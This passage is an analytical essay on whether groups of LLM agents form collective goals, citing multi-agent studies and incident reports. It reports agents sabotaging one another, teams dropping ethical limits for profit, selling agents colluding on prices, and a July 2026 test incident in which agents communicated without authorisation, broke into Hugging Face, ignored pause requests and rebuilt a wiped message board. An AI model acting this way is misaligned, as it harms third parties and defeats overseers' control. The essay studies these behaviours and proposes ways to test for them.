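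De Marzo and colleagues call these reversals "collective misalignment". The term sounds more alarming than it should, because it means only that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. A group of cat lovers that ended up supporting dogs would qualify. The researchers measured each agent's leaning while showing it other agents' opinions, rather than in isolation. Rewording the prompt didn't change the shape of the rule but could move a pair of opinions across the boundary.

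### What the magnet shows

The same equation describes a simple magnet, in which each atom behaves like a tiny compass needle that tends to line up with the others. β is higher when the magnet is colder, and *h* is an outside magnetic field. A cold enough magnet can stay magnetised against a weak field, just as the agents can stay agreed on B.

Both pass a simple self-correction test. When β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, the group reaches its majority for B from any starting point with less than 29 percent support for A, and it returns there if a few agents switch to A. But a magnet also returns to its original direction after a small disturbance, and few people would say that it has a goal.

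If the test also requires a separate signal between the error and the response, the group of agents passes and the magnet fails. The agents respond to a list of opinions, which researchers can hide or falsify while leaving the agents intact. Atoms in a magnet act on one another directly, with no list to falsify. We therefore can't tell from a system's equation alone whether it passes this stricter test. We also need to know how its parts influence one another.

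Even under the stricter test, the agents' target would be agreement, not opinion B. If something pushes the group past its tipping point, it will hold on to A at least as firmly as it held on to B. We also can't use "the group wants to agree" to predict which opinion will win or when a majority for B will collapse, but we can predict both from the rule for a single agent. By Dennett's test, it is better to describe these groups as 50 agents that tend to follow the majority.

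### Preferences that depend on group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a better candidate for a preference that belongs to a group. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five meetings but could not see the rest of the population's choices. The researchers calculated how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly.

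In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference agents had before they first met, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes produced one among agents that had been neutral. A group of neutral agents can become biased if they react unevenly to experience. For example, an agent with no initial preference may be slightly more likely, after a failed match, to switch from the first word to the second than from the second to the first. Over many meetings, this small difference can lead the whole group to use the second word.

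Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63 percent of runs ended with "African" in the smallest of four populations, 72 and 98 percent in the next two, and 100 percent in the largest. Agents based on Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but the collective preference switched to "gay" in groups of six or more. Early accidents can decide the result in a small group but tend to average out in a large one. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

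Someone who tested only an agent's first choice could therefore be badly wrong about a large population's preference. But that preference is new only compared with the first choice. Flint and colleagues could calculate it from how individual agents responded to their histories, without attributing anything to the group. The agents were trying to earn points, and either word would have earned them the same number.

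Whether the winning word is a target also depends on how the group would respond to a disturbance. For some models and word pairs, the mathematics implies that agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, so a few dissenters could start shifting the group back to the favoured one. For others, agreement on either word is stable, and a group pushed far enough towards one word would stay there. Groups of the first kind are more like a thermostat with a single setting, though the setting is only a convention about which word to use.

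### Teams with a job to do

Most teams of AI agents get their goal from whoever sets them up. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team pursues its assignment differently from a single agent using the same model.

The researchers used 12 tasks in which unethical choices could bring better business results. In 10 of them, a team of AI consultants advised a client. They based these on cases that American regulators had brought against companies, including a lender accused of discrimination. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The recommender could attract more readers by promoting false stories, and the hospital system could save money by treating fewer patients.

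With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but about 78 percent of the ethics gap remained when the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

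The agents' messages suggest why. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and their instructions no longer included the ethical limits. An agent asked only for financial projections did not consider who might be harmed. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and later stopped writing to them. If some agents refused to take part, the rest carried on without them.

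When the team carries on without the agents who object, it recovers from an interruption and returns to producing its proposal. By the self-correction test, the team therefore has the goal its client assigned, which is to deliver a proposal. The evidence that it also has the goal of maximising profit regardless of ethical limits is much weaker. To test for that goal, researchers could write the limits into every agent's instructions. If narrow instructions caused the gap, most of it should disappear, whereas a team determined to maximise profit would look for ways around the limits. Shen and colleagues found that adding reviewers was not enough, but reviewers can also miss problems because their own jobs are too narrow.

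The ethics gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. GPT models showed no consistent gap. So teamwork does not always make agents behave worse, and testing one agent does not reliably show how a team will behave.

### A contest between three agents

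Copies of a model can also have conflicting goals. Anthropic told three copies to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. With two older models, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement.

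In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one run, the two losing agents accepted the winner's language, Rust, and gave up the jobs their users had assigned them.

Of all these experiments, this contest comes closest to showing a group goal that arose from interaction. Nobody gave the agents the goal of using whichever language performed best, and none of them began with it. They also followed the result when it defeated their own goals, much as a court follows a procedure its members have accepted even when most of them dislike the verdict.

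Two things weaken the case. The agent that wanted Rust looked for a test that would appear neutral but favour Rust, so the result partly reflected one member's goal. The agreement also settled only one dispute. The agents would look more like a single agent if they applied the same rule to later disagreements, including ones the Rust agent lost.

### Test agents that formed a group

In July 2026, a much larger group formed during tests at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well its models could find weaknesses in software, and it intended the agents to work separately. Many of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

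OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that divided up the work and adopted goals from one another. Some stopped asking what would help with their own task and worked for what they called the "swarm" or "collective". OpenAI wiped an earlier board while repairing a system, without its response team realising what the board was, and the agents later set up another.

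*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some of the about 1,200 participating agents risked failing their own test to get information for the others, often when they had little left to lose.

However, the group was far from unified. Agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some objected to particular actions on ethical grounds, and others left the board after deciding what was happening there was wrong. The group stayed focused on getting through its test, as Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and did not develop a grander aim.

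The agents pursued even that goal under a false belief. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they thought the grading system would reject it, so they kept working for no benefit. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of incidents like this one, observes that a collective can coordinate well while holding false beliefs. The intentional stance easily predicts the wasted effort from a wish to pass and a mistaken belief about the grading, but the prediction works just as well if we attribute that wish and belief to each agent separately.

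### A group goal or many copies?

The return of the message board, which looks like the strongest evidence that the collective was maintaining itself, could also be the result of agents acting independently. The second board appeared after OpenAI had restarted its tests and many similar agents were again stuck on very hard tasks. If 1,000 agents are stuck and each has a 1 in 200 chance of leaving a request for help where others might find it, the chance that at least one will do so is more than 99 percent. The chance is the same if someone wipes the board and starts another 1,000 agents.

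A supply of similar agents with similar problems is enough to explain why the board recovered, without any goal of keeping the group together. If agents protected the board when it no longer helped anyone pass a test, that would be evidence of such a goal.

The agents' sacrifices are harder to explain in this way. An agent with little left to lose gives up little by helping, but it still needs a reason to help. Training may provide one. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents worked together on the same task. An agent trained this way may treat a request from another agent as part of its job. In one case, an agent had doubts about an action and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. A thousand agents with this habit could produce a great deal of cooperation, and some sacrifice, without the group having a goal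 of its own.

Anderson offers two possible explanations: contact with the swarm made each agent behave worse, or the swarm was itself an agent that was less well aligned than its members. The agents' reasoning provides direct evidence that they influenced one another. Treating the swarm as an agent would help only if it let us predict behaviour that we could not predict from the agents' tasks, beliefs and readiness to follow one another.

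Copies that share a goal and help one another can do as much damage as a collective agent, so the distinction may not matter much to a company under attack. It matters more for stopping them. If the agents cooperate because they are stuck, giving them an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task should remove much of the reason for the group to form, but it would not stop a group whose goal had become independent of the tests.

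### What selection retains

To apply the selection test, we need to know what varied, what was retained, and what retained it. When a company trains a model by reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. The training process, which engineers set up, adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

OpenAI found that severe cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. If training strengthened this habit because it helped agents score well, then the habit's function is to earn rewards for the agent that has it. The increase alone does not prove this, because the habit might have been a by-product of rewards for authorised teamwork. Either way, selection did not act on the group that later formed on the message board.

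Training could give a team functions of its own if engineers scored whole teams and gave every member the team's score. Training would then retain whatever made some teams do better than others, even if it disadvantaged individual members. An agent's readiness to sacrifice its own part of a task would have a function at the level of the team, like a lookout's warning that benefits everyone in its group. Agents trained this way might carry the habit into a group that nobody had planned, where it would serve whatever the other agents happened to be doing.

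Companies also select among finished teams. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of their consultancy and also varied how many agents were told to ignore ethics. Teams with fewer of these agents had higher ethics scores and lower business scores. A company that knew only the business scores and kept the highest-scoring teams would therefore tend to keep agents that ignored ethics. Ignoring ethics would then have the function of raising the business score, and the harm to customers would be a by-product.

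Anderson suggests that selection may also act on swarms. When monitoring or chance shuts swarms down, the most persistent and best hidden will survive, and he expects these to be the more ambitious ones. The claim about persistence is sound if there are many swarms and the differences between them last. A message board that disappeared and the one that replaced it are a very small population, and the second may not have inherited anything from the first. Future models might inherit something by training on accounts of the incident, though Anderson does not expect a large effect.

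The step from persistence to ambition is less convincing. Anderson argues that agents with ambitious goals need more help and so are more likely to recruit others. But a modest goal shared by thousands of agents, such as passing a difficult test, may cause a swarm to re-form more reliably than an ambitious goal held by only a few. The one large example so far fits the modest-goal explanation better.

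### How to tell a collective goal from correlated ones

An obvious experiment is to stop the agents communicating. If they still behave the same way, as the agents that chose the same name for their code probably would have, their behaviour is correlated, not collective. But the isolation has to be thorough. When Anthropic had agents run competing sellers and gave them a private channel, they openly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public list. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* likewise reports coordination resembling collusion among agents that had not been told to collude. To tell whether such sellers are responding to one another or merely reasoning alike, an experimenter would have to hide the public prices too.

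Statistics can help when nobody can isolate the agents. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. For example, a lamp might be on when exactly one of two switches is up, and off otherwise. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, we need to know both positions to predict the lamp's state better than chance. Identical copies of an agent tend to provide the same information instead.

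Riedl's groups of 10 agents guessed numbers without seeing one another's guesses and learned only whether the group was too high or too low. Groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. When Riedl gave the agents different personalities and told them to think about what others might do, their contributions began to complement one another in pursuit of the target. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), performance improved only when a group had both alignment and complementary contributions.

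Synergy is evidence that a group is more than a set of copies, but not that it has a goal. For example, two switches and a lamp have perfect synergy but no goal. And in Riedl's experiment, the experimenter set the target.

More informative experiments would make the agents' individual goals conflict with the supposed goal of the group:

| Change | If the agents only have matching goals | If the group has its own goal |
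|---|---|---|
| Some agents learn that they have passed their own test | They stop | They keep working for the others |
| An agent with an essential role disappears | Others fill the role only if it helps them | Another takes over, even at a cost to its own task |
| New members arrive with different tasks | The group's direction changes with its membership | The newcomers take up the existing goal |

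A general habit of helping would also produce some of the results in the last column. An agent that has passed its own test may keep working because others ask it to. Researchers could test for this by having one member ask for help with something that does not serve the group's supposed goal, or that would set it back. An agent that helps out of habit would probably agree, while one committed to the group's goal would refuse. During the July incident, helping another agent and advancing the search for a way to pass the test usually required the same actions, so the record is poor evidence for one explanation over the other.

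The strongest evidence for collective goals would be a group that kept pursuing the same outcome after its original members had gone, the group's tasks had changed and nobody was rewarding the pursuit. Researchers would still need to compare the collective-goal explanation with a detailed model of the individual members, as in the causal test for collective agency. That model would have to include the members' tendency to copy and obey one another. None of the groups described here has passed such a test.
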